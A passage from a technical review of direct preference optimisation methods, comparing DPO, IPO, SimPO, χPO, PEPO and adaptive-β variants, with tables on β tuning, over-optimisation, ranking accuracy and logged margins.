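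The final divergence clearly depended on β under every loss, including DPO. This contradicts the strongest form of the overfitting argument, in which the reference model fails to constrain DPO at any β. It also supports the original view that β controls drift, at least over one epoch.

IPO drifted less from the reference model than DPO at the same β and seemed less prone to over-optimisation. At 6.9 billion parameters, its win rate hardly declined. This is the best evidence here for limiting the gap, but Rafailov and colleagues describe the comparison at equal β, not equal KL divergence. Their version of IPO pulls the gap towards 1/β, while DPO keeps widening it. IPO should therefore drift less at a given β, but raising β would also make DPO drift less. IPO would have to win more often than DPO at the same KL divergence to show that the limit itself improves the text.

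SLiC complicates the case for limiting the gap. Its hinge loss stops widening a gap at 1/β, which is also IPO's target. If the main harm came from pushing apart pairs that were already well separated, SLiC should have performed like IPO, but it performed much like DPO. Unlike SLiC, IPO widens the gap less strongly as it nears the target and narrows gaps that exceed it, and either difference could matter.

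The results across model sizes are also evidence against overfitting. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost at once, whereas larger models should overfit the labels more because they can fit each pair more independently. The smallest model also relied more on answer length, which explained more of the variation in its log-probability ratios than in those of larger models. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity learns simple features, such as length, and extrapolates from them. Adding a length penalty did not remove the decline.

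Held-out loss was again a poor guide to quality in a later experiment. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback for several epochs. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. Higher held-out losses went with better win rates, so stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have meant choosing a weaker checkpoint. The decline came much later than in the Reddit runs, but the models, data and opponent differed, and Barla and colleagues trained only small added adapters.

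### Answers outside the data

Quality may fall so early under all three losses because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. In the bandit dataset discussed earlier, a and b each beat the other once and c never appears. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for a, b and c minimise the DPO loss, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, even though nobody has judged c.

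They then built a small tree with three choices at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained a recurrent network first to imitate three of these sequences and then on a single comparison between two. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the preference data at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings put the probability in different places, as expected when many policies minimise the same loss.

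The tree is an extreme case, with one comparison and no related prompts to learn from. In the Reddit experiment, the preferred answers also lost probability during training, but the win rate rose at first and dropped only as their probability fell further.

### Published rankings and retuned ones

Direct comparisons in 2024 suggested that limiting the gap hurts and requiring a minimum gap helps. On the base version of Mistral-7B, Meng and colleagues reported length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 11.8% for IPO, which limits the gap, 15.1% for DPO, and 21.5% for SimPO, which requires a minimum. On the base version of Llama 3, IPO again trailed DPO, by 14.4% to 18.2%.

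In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) checked how much such rankings depend on tuning. They compared eight losses, starting from the same fine-tuned model each time, and added a β to the two losses that lacked one, ORPO and ASFT. For most losses they searched at least six values of β and three or four learning rates, then reported the best setting.

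The table gives results for chat, summaries and mathematics. The chat scores come from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts. Their confidence intervals are about 2 points either way. The mathematics score is the average of six tests.

| Loss | Best β for chat | Chat, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B (%) | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
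| Before preference training | – | 2.6 | 35.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 0.003 | 19.0 | 91.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 0.001 | 19.1 | 91.4 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 1.0 | 21.5 | 91.6 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 20.9 | 90.2 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 0.003 | 17.3 | 92.6 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 0.0003 | 15.1 | 91.8 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.0003 | 15.2 | 91.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 0.1 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 30.8 |

After retuning, DPO and IPO performed almost equally on all three tasks. SimPO scored higher than both in chat, though the difference may be noise, and lower in mathematics. IPO had the highest length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of all eight losses on Mistral-7B, the model family where it had come last in the earlier comparison.

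Unequal tuning probably explains most of the old ranking of methods. On the 8-billion-parameter model, choosing a good β raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT. For comparison, SimPO's published lead over DPO was 6.4 points. The best values of β lie far from the usual default. DPO did best at 0.003 in chat, but in mathematics it did best at 0.1 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.05 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

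The retuned comparison also has gaps. SimPO was tested at only one learning rate on the 8-billion-parameter chat model, with γ/β fixed at 0.5, and several losses did best at the edge of the range of learning rates. The search could easily have missed a small real advantage for any of the leading losses.

IPO's best setting was β = 0.001, which gives a target gap of 1/(2β) = 500, compared with 5 at the common default of 0.1. The table below shows how much of the initial push remains at various gaps, using the best chat settings for the 8-billion-parameter model. A negative number means the loss shrinks the gap.

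| Gap h | DPO, β = 0.003 | IPO, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 93% | 90% |
| 100 | 85% | 80% |
| 200 | 71% | 60% |
| 500 | 36% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 9% | −100% |

The two losses treat pairs almost the same up to a gap of about 200. In Kruzhilov's experiments with plain gradient descent, the widest average gap on held-out pairs was 152. If the gaps here were similar, IPO matched DPO in chat by hardly limiting the gap. In mathematics the limit was tighter, with a best target of 10 at 7 billion parameters and 100 at 14 billion, but IPO still did no better than DPO.

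Results depended more on whether a loss uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO do, or scores each answer separately, as the other four do. On the 8-billion-parameter chat model, all four difference-based losses beat all four others on every benchmark. If the grouping were irrelevant, the chance of such a clean split would be 1 in 70. The groups did not separate on the easier summarisation task, and results on a 3-billion-parameter chat model were mixed.

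Cal-DPO tries to stop the probabilities of preferred answers from falling by giving each answer its own target. This kept preferred answers likely in Mouiche and Bahi's small experiment, but here Cal-DPO scored below DPO in both chat and mathematics, so keeping those answers likely did not produce better text. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses of this kind use some of the model's capacity to move all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which leaves less for ranking the hard pairs.

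### Moving the reference model during training

If drift from the starting model were harmful in itself, letting the reference model follow the policy should make things worse. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tried this in two ways. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every fixed number of steps. A soft update blends them after every step:

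$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\, \pi + (1-\alpha)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

The blend applies to the models' parameters, and α sets how quickly the reference model follows the policy. At α = 0.6, the reference model trails the policy by less than one step on average.

A hard update resets every gap to zero, so the push returns to full strength. With IPO, it also sets a new target, 1/(2β) beyond the policy's current log-odds. After ten updates, a loss with a nominal limit of 5 could move the log-odds by 50 from their starting point. Updating the reference model therefore weakens both the upper limit and the original KL penalty.

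They expect an improvement because the DPO loss flattens as the gap grows. If the preferred answer's probability has begun to fall by then, the loss does little to reverse the fall. Resetting the gap restores the curvature. In the tree experiment, averaged over 100 runs, updating the reference model reduced the probability of sequences outside the data.

The results on language models are more mixed. Updated and fixed reference models were compared on Pythia at three sizes, on dialogue and on Reddit summaries. With hard updates every 512 steps, the model trained with an updated reference won more often than it lost in 10 of the 12 comparisons for DPO and IPO. With soft updates at α = 0.6, it did so in only 5 of 12.

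On the base version of Llama 3, the gains look much larger. Hard updates raised DPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.2% to 27.7%, and soft updates raised IPO's from 14.4% to 29.5%. But the baseline figures come from Meng and colleagues' published table, and nobody retuned the baseline methods. In the later retuning study, both DPO and IPO scored above 23% on Llama 3.1 8B with a fixed reference model and the same datasets. The base models differ slightly, but better tuning could account for more than half of the apparent gain.

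A fairer test varied β for both versions on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 scored the answers for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL divergence, the two versions did equally well. At higher divergence, quality fell with the fixed reference model, while the version with an updated reference reached a higher peak and stayed better. The difference was well under 1 point on a 10-point scale, and the test used only 150 provocative prompts. Still, the test shows that two policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model can differ in quality, so KL divergence alone does not measure how much quality has been lost.

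### A stronger penalty where the data are thin

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty measures the wrong quantity because it depends on the logarithm of each change in probability. The logarithm grows too slowly to prevent a huge increase in the probability of an answer that the dataset hardly covers.

Suppose training has estimated the rewards of all answers, with some error e(y) for each answer. If the answers in the dataset came from the reference model, the estimates are accurate on average for the answers that this model tends to give. The policy needs them to be accurate for the answers that it gives itself. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two:

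$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The coefficient $C^{\pi}$ measures how much errors can grow when the policy changes. Apart from a constant shift and scale, it is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference model. Penalising that divergence therefore penalises answers in proportion to how little information the data provides about them.

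Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer to some prompt a probability of 1 in 100,000, and training wrongly estimates that answer's reward at 1 while correctly estimating the reward of every other answer at 0. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the optimal policy for these estimates gives the bad answer 18% of the time. The KL divergence is only 1.6, but the coefficient is about 3,300, so the average error under the policy can be 57 times the typical error on the data.

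Raising β would prevent this but make the policy worse on other prompts. For example, on a second prompt, the reference model gives one answer 30% of the time, and that answer really is better than the rest by 1. The table compares the optimal policies on both prompts.

| Penalty | Probability of the bad, rare answer | Probability of the good, common answer |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 18% | 99.99% |
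| KL, β = 0.46 | 0.009% | 79% |
| KL plus chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 0.009% | 99.7% |

The combined penalty suppresses the rare answer as strongly as the higher β does, but doesn't lose most of the benefit on the common one. This is because, when rewards span a range R, the combined penalty lets the optimal policy multiply an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for KL alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

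The change to DPO is small. With ρ for the ratio π/π_ref, the loss of chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(\rho_w) - \beta\,\phi(\rho_l)\big), \qquad \phi(\rho) = \rho + \log \rho$$

DPO uses log ρ alone, whereas Huang and colleagues add ρ to it. The added ρ matters little when an answer has become less likely but dominates when it has become much more likely. Because ρ can grow without bound, they also clip the difference inside the logistic function. They keep the KL part because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation of a DPO-like loss.

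They prove that, with n comparisons, the policy's expected reward falls short of any chosen competitor's by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here π* is the competitor, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound depends only on the competitor's coverage, so the trained policy can match any policy whose answers the data cover well. For DPO, the known guarantees depend instead on the worst coverage of any policy in the class. Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which tuning the temperature β cannot be enough, because every value makes DPO either over-optimise or stay too close to the reference model.

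The guarantee holds only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the language model can represent the ideal policy, and its implied rewards stay within a known range. The hidden constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. To get the bound as stated, the developer must choose β using the competitor's coverage, which is normally unknown. With a default choice, the bound grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. The most important condition is that the answers in the dataset come from the reference model, but in UltraFeedback they came from many models, including GPT-4.

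### An ensemble in place of a known data source

Barla and colleagues remove that last condition with a method called PEPO, which splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each. It multiplies the policies' probabilities by correction factors that put them on a common scale, then takes the lowest result for each answer, so an answer scores highly only if it does so under every policy. Finally, it rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

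Suppose one policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. Without the correction factors, the lowest probabilities for the three answers are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05, which become 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08 after rescaling. A gains because the policies agree on it. B and C each had a high probability under only one policy, which may be due to a few misleading labels in that policy's part of the data.

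Each policy's loss, −log σ(βh + λ), also contains a positive shift λ. This is a target margin with its sign reversed, so the preferred answer needs a smaller lead. In the theory, λ depends on how often each comparison occurs. The best βh falls from 1.39 to 0.69 if an answer wins 8 of 10 comparisons, but only to 1.29 if it wins 80 of 100. The shift therefore limits the gap most where labels are few, whereas IPO uses the same target for every pair.

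The resulting guarantee again depends only on how well the data cover the competitor, and the developer doesn't need to know the source of the answers or the coverage coefficient. But the proof treats every prompt and every complete answer as a separate entry in a table, and the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. That number is enormous for text of any length, so the bound gives no useful figure for a language model. The theory also calls for more policies than the experiments used. It requires 32 policies for one prompt, 20 answers and a 5% chance of failure, whereas the main experiments worked best with two or three.

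A small simulation shows why the source of the data matters. One of three actions was best, and it made up 93% of the answers in the data. When the reference model matched the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. When the reference model instead gave the best action a probability of 0.025%, χPO treated that action's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse one. PEPO still chose the best action, because the data covered it well and PEPO's policies agreed about it.

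On UltraFeedback, when L was large enough, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off over the epochs in which DPO's declined. Making L too large hurt the 7-billion-parameter models because each policy learned from less data. The next table compares PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a likelihood term, which has a similar guarantee under stricter conditions. It gives each method's win rate at its best epoch, measured against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.

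| Starting model | PEPO (%) | χPO (%) | DPO plus likelihood term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. However, the larger runs used a simplified version of PEPO that the theorem does not cover. They combined the policies one token at a time, because exact sampling from the combined policy means drawing whole answers and rejecting many of them. Changing λ made little difference within the range tested, which suggests that agreement between the policies produced most of the gain. PEPO also generates text more slowly than DPO and produces no single set of weights, so a developer can use it only as the last stage of training.

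## Does a wider gap mean a better model?

The gap measures only how far the policy's odds have moved from the reference model's. A policy with a wide gap may still favour the dispreferred answer, and it may have lost abilities that the preference pairs don't test. Training software logs the gap throughout a DPO run, usually multiplied by β, and developers often treat a rise as progress. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, cites rising accuracy and reward margin as evidence of "effective preference learning".

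### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

A policy ranks a pair correctly when it gives the preferred answer the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often four released chat models rank pairs correctly on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset.

| Model | Correct by log-probability per token (%) | Correct by total log-probability (%) | Ideal, by total (%) |
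|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (DPO) | 54 | 42 | 99 |
| Tulu 2 7B (DPO) | 53 | 42 | 99 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54 | 40 | 93 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53 | 40 | 99 |

Guessing would give 50%. The totals fall below that, probably because the preferred answer is usually the longer one. The last column gives the median accuracy, over a range of β, that perfect training on the judges' true proportions would reach. This figure assumes training on these same pairs, but the released models learned mainly from other data, so part of the shortfall may come from having to generalise.

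The form of the loss explains much of the rest. The gap is h = ℓ − ℓ_ref, where ℓ and ℓ_ref are again the policy's and the reference model's log-odds. The ranking depends only on ℓ, but the loss depends on h, so DPO rewards improvement over the reference model regardless of how that model ranked the responses.

| | ℓ_ref | ℓ after training | Gap h | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
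| Pair A | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.474 | Preferred |
| Pair B | −20 | −5 | 15 | 0.201 | Dispreferred |

Pair B has the wider gap and the lower loss, yet the policy still makes its dispreferred answer about 150 times as probable as the preferred one. Pair B also counts as correct in the accuracy reported in training logs. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines accuracy as how often the preferred answer's reward exceeds the other's, which happens whenever h is positive. Such pairs help explain why Meng and colleagues found that only about half of DPO's training pairs were correctly ranked by probability per token.

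Correct ranking requires h to exceed −ℓ_ref. Putting that value into the loss gives the condition that Chen and colleagues prove:

$$\ell > 0 \iff \mathcal{L} < -\log \sigma(-\beta\, \ell_{\text{ref}})$$

If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, any loss below the starting value of 0.693 means the trained model does too. Otherwise, the loss required depends on how strongly the reference model preferred the rejected response. The table also gives the push remaining when the pair changes order, as a share of the initial push.

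| ℓ_ref | Loss required, β = 0.1 | Push remaining, β = 0.1 | Push remaining, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.474 | 76% | 98% |
| −10 | 0.313 | 54% | 95% |
| −20 | 0.127 | 24% | 90% |
| −50 | 0.007 | 1.3% | 76% |

Long answers can easily produce an error of 50. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer than its rival starts with a log-probability about 50 lower. At β = 0.1, the gradient from such a pair almost vanishes before the model ranks the preferred answer higher. Lowering β keeps the gradient strong for longer, but it also lets the model move further from the reference model.

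Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on human-labelled dialogues, with three seeds each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs by the time the held-out loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because gaps widened on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the held-out loss had begun to rise. Since these were training pairs, poor generalisation cannot explain the result. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers beforehand made little difference, because it gives the model no information about the rejected answers.

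Even perfect optimisation would not correct every pair that the reference model misranks. At the optimum shared by DPO and RLHF, the policy's log-odds are the reference log-odds, ℓ_ref, plus the reward difference divided by β. If 80% of judges prefer an answer, the optimal policy can correct a reference error of up to 13.9 in log-odds when β = 0.1, but only 1.39 when β = 1. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods pursue different objectives when the reference error exceeds this limit. The limit correctly identifies when the optimal policy misranks a pair, but the methods remain equivalent beyond it. DPO's derivation uses only the change in log-odds from the reference, and both methods produce the same misranking when the KL penalty outweighs the preference.

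Their geometric account is more useful. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches a hinge loss:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\beta} \to \max(0,\; \ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell)$$

If the reference model favours the wrong answer, its log-odds set a negative target margin, and a policy can meet that margin while also favouring the wrong answer.

IPO has the same weakness. A pair that meets IPO's target exactly ends with log-odds of ℓ_ref + 1/(2τ), so it is ranked correctly only if the target, 1/(2τ), exceeds the reference model's error. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and a perfect fit leaves a pair misranked if the reference model had it wrong by more than 5. Raising τ to prevent overfitting lowers the target and therefore leaves more pairs in the wrong order. SimPO avoids this mismatch because a positive difference between its per-token rewards always means a correct ranking by that measure.

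### Better ranking, worse writing

A policy could rank every recorded pair correctly and still generate poor responses. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate during one epoch of DPO on Pythia-2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses. Both measures rose early on, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept improving while the win rate fell, even though the held-out loss was still falling.

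They also trained nine versions in which they multiplied the reference model's log-odds by factors from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the reference term was strong, so misranked pairs are a poor reason to remove the reference model altogether. The experiments used a small model and prompts from the training set, but the pattern matches a result from Meng and colleagues. When they raised the target margin, ranking on held-out pairs kept improving after the win rate had peaked.

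### Thirteen values of β

Ranking and win rate don't measure whether a model can still reason or follow a format. Marco Pollanen tested these abilities directly in *The Viscosity of Logic*. He trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, starting from the base model each time. Every run in the main sweep took 200 steps with four pairs per step. Pollanen scored the models on 14 short probes by subtracting the wrong answer's log-probability per token from the right answer's, so a positive score means the model favours the right answer.

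The table gives some of the results for Mistral-7B. The last column divides the logged margin by β.

| β | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Negation | Logged margin | Margin divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 4.44 | 4.25 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 2.34 | −0.62 | 3.59 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | 2.68 | −0.52 | 3.88 | 5.8 | 1,450 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 2.67 | −1.11 | 3.61 | 7.3 | 913 |
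| 0.010 | 0.04 | 2.75 | −0.90 | 3.66 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | 2.72 | −1.09 | 3.67 | 4.5 | 375 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 2.67 | −1.17 | 3.17 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −1.24 | 2.02 | 8.3 | 83 |

The logic score was positive only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and was −0.06 at 0.009. Pollanen describes this narrow band as a phase transition. Arithmetic hardly changed, while negation weakened at high β. Qwen's scores changed gradually, and LLaMA's logic score stayed negative even when Pollanen varied the learning rate twentyfold.

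The band looks less remarkable if one considers the three logic probes separately. Mistral favoured the right answer to one syllogism at every β, but never to a question about ordering. It favoured the right answer to the other syllogism only at β = 0.001, which had the lowest average score. It therefore got two of the three probes right at that β and one at every other β, including those in the supposedly good band.

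The logic score also varied by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 across five seeds at β = 0.006. That is nearly as large as the highest score in the band, so it matters little whether the average crosses zero. It is safer to conclude that logic scores were higher between 0.008 and 0.020 than at either end of the sweep. β's effect on step size might explain part of this pattern, though Pollanen used AdamW, which should cancel most of that effect.

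### What the logged margin measures

The paper reports a correlation of −0.91 between LLaMA's final margin and its logic score across the 13 runs. Pollanen concludes that selecting a model by its margin can favour one with weaker reasoning. But a correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, so even a small decline in the logic score can produce a strong correlation. Pollanen also calls LLaMA's logic profile flat, which is hard to reconcile with a serious loss of ability.

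It also matters whether the logged margin is the gap h or β times the gap. Pollanen specifies neither the training software nor the scaling. If his margins are plain gaps, the gap on Mistral grew from 1.4 to 8.3 as β rose. That would be odd under AdamW, since a smaller β should let the gap grow for longer. If the margins include β, the gap shrank from about 3,000 to 83, which is the expected direction. But 3,000 is about twenty times the widest average gap in Kruzhilov's experiments, so this reading is somewhat doubtful too.

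For Mistral, the published scores make it possible to calculate the correlations both ways.

| Ability | Correlation with logged margin | Correlation with margin divided by β |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.27 | −0.61 |
| Format | −0.70 | +0.65 |
| Negation | −0.64 | +0.58 |

All three correlations change sign. If the margins include β, the runs with wider gaps had better format and negation scores and worse logic scores. The format correlation depends heavily on the single run at β = 0.0005. The LLaMA result may therefore come from comparing logged margins between runs with different β, and may not be evidence that a wider gap harms reasoning.

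### Lowering β partway through training

Pollanen also tested whether the order of β values matters. He trained one group of Mistral models at β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and another at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for 200 more. Each group had five seeds.

| Ability | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
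| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen attributes the lower scores to lasting damage from the higher β, and advises against starting with a high β and then reducing it. But the models that changed β also trained for twice as long. No group spent all 400 steps at 0.01, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of extra training. The scores also vary a good deal between runs: in the main sweep, the run at β = 0.01 scored +1.25 on resisting false claims, two points above the five-seed average for the same setting in this experiment.

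*Capability Traps in DPO*, the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), keeps the claim about order but describes the damage differently. Its lay summary reports lasting harm to mathematics and formatting, whereas the preprint reported harm to logic and formatting. Both versions report this effect only for formatting. The summary also says one model's logic fell sharply while its preference score rose, which is stronger wording than the preprint's account of LLaMA supports.

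### What to watch instead

Tang (2026) tested this more directly in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*. Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on 161 pairs of actions and compared 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length on simulated customer-service tasks. The table shows three of these combinations. "Preferred reward" is positive when the policy gives the preferred actions a higher probability than the reference model does.

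| β | Steps | Logged margin | Accuracy | Preferred reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 2.83 | 0.93 | +0.03 | Average task score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 3.93 | 0.91 | −0.28 | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 5.05 | 0.94 | −1.16 | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

Dividing the margins by β would not change the conclusion here. The gaps would be about 14, 20 and 34, and the widest would still belong to the worst model, which also had the highest accuracy. The runs at β = 0.20 differed only in length, so the 50 extra steps widened the gap and ruined the banking score. In *Thomson*, by contrast, a growing margin accompanied better results on held-out tasks, so the margin alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

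Tang found the sign of the preferred reward to be the most useful warning across the 16 runs. Developers can check it without extra work, because Hugging Face and Thinking Machines both log the rewards of preferred and dispreferred answers separately. Theory also gives a reason to check it. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many losses push in the same local direction and differ only in how they weight it, and that margin-based losses often suppress the preferred answer along with the dispreferred one.

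Still, the threshold of zero does not apply everywhere. Tang tested one model on the tasks that had supplied the training pairs, and a correct tool call has fewer equivalent forms than a chat reply. In chat, displacement is often benign, so a falling preferred reward is a reason to read the model's outputs before discarding the model.

The logged margin divided by β and the policy's own log-odds are the useful quantities for comparing values of β. The log-odds show whether the policy now ranks the pair correctly. Neither quantity can replace tests of generated text. Pollanen recommends testing several kinds of ability, with at least three seeds near any apparent best β. *Thomson* also checks variety by measuring the reward a model can reach with several attempts at held-out tasks. Its final DPO checkpoint beat the starting model at every number of attempts tested, so single answers had improved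 without a loss of good alternatives.

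## Should temperature or margin vary from pair to pair?

A preference dataset mixes pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong with pairs in which the two are almost equally good. A single β or γ treats them alike. Several research groups have tried varying these settings from pair to pair, but they disagree about which pairs should get the higher value.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, began with an experiment on two versions of a set of human-labelled dialogues. In the original version, the two answers were often close in quality. In the other, they replaced each dispreferred answer with one written by Pythia-2.8B, so the preferred answer was usually clearly better. When they trained Pythia-1.4B on the close pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered its win rate from 42% to 33%. On the clear pairs, a higher β tended to help.

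This is good evidence that β should be tuned for each dataset, as Mahadik and colleagues also found. It is weaker evidence for varying β within a dataset, because each run used the same β for all its pairs.

### Setting β from the policy's own margin

Wu and colleagues measure how clear a pair is by the policy's implicit reward margin, M = β₀h, where β₀ is a base temperature, usually 0.1. Each batch of training pairs then gets its own β:

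$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\big[1 + a(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is the batch's average margin, $M_0$ is a running average over recent batches, and $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly β responds. The method also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs whose M is far from $M_0$. A very large M suggests that the model can learn little more from the pair, and a very negative M suggests that the pair is mislabelled.

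Clear and close pairs in the same batch still share one β, and averaging M over the batch keeps β similar from batch to batch. If M has a standard deviation of 2 across pairs, its average over 64 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.25. At a = 0.6, β then usually stays within about 15% of its base value.

Wu and colleagues also tried a separate β for every pair, on mixtures of the two datasets. It did worse than a fixed β.

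| Share of clear pairs | Fixed β (%) | β per batch (%) | β per pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2 | 57.7 | 49.2 |
| 40% | 29.2 | 34.9 | 16.8 |

The linear rule may be the cause. It makes β negative whenever M is more than 1/a below $M_0$, and a negative β reverses the loss, so training favours the dispreferred answer. *Margin Adaptive DPO* makes a similar objection to the batch version. A rule that kept β positive might do better, so these results don't rule out varying β by pair.

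On the original dialogues, β-DPO raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate from 51.5%, under DPO with β = 0.1, to 57.1%. Varying β without the filter gave 55.2%, and the filter alone gave 53.4%. A further test covered base values of 0.3 and 0.9 but nothing lower, although a low β had worked better on this dataset in the motivating experiment. A better-tuned fixed β might therefore have closed part of the gap. On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO's length-adjusted gains over DPO were 2.6 points for Mistral-7B and 2.9 for Llama 3 8B.

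Another result hints at a low β. With $M_0$ fixed at 10, the win rate was 56.8%, almost as high as with the running average. But with that $M_0$ and a = 0.6, the printed rule would make β negative for any batch with an average margin below about 8. Either the margins were very large or the software kept β above some floor. If there was a floor, much of the training may have used a very small, constant β.

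Later reruns of β-DPO gave very different results. It was the strongest baseline in *Margin Adaptive DPO*. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, it won only 8.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its answers were more than twice as long.

### Setting β by perturbing it

ε-DPO, introduced in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025), adjusts β for each pair in small steps. It estimates what the policy's log-odds for a pair would be at a slightly lower and higher β. It does this by mixing trained and reference logits, as Liu, Guo and colleagues did to move a finished model between temperatures, so it needs no extra runs of either model.

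A pair gets the lower value, β/(1+ε), if its log-odds rise steadily as β falls, and the higher value, β/(1−ε), if they rise steadily as β rises. Otherwise its β stays the same. After each step, the average β across the batch becomes the new β for all pairs.

The formula for the mixture shows what this test measures. If one mixed whole answers with weight λ on the policy, the log-odds would be

$$\ell(\lambda) = \ell_{\text{ref}} + \lambda h$$

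A lower β corresponds to a larger λ, so the log-odds would rise as β falls whenever the gap is positive. Every pair with a positive gap would get a lower β, and every pair with a negative gap a higher one. The actual method mixes token by token, which changes the slope at λ = 1 to

$$h - (K_w - K_l)$$

where K is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions, added up along each answer. Longer answers accumulate more of it, so a difference in length can reverse the decision.

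ε-DPO therefore tends to do the opposite of β-DPO. Lee and colleagues confirm that the pairs assigned a higher β have smaller margins on average. They regard these as confusing pairs that need a stronger push, and they doubt that M measures quality at all. In one of their examples, a user asks about the singer Bessie Smith. The preferred answer gives only links, while the other tries to tell her life story. The policy's margin on this pair was 88, although the label looks close to wrong.

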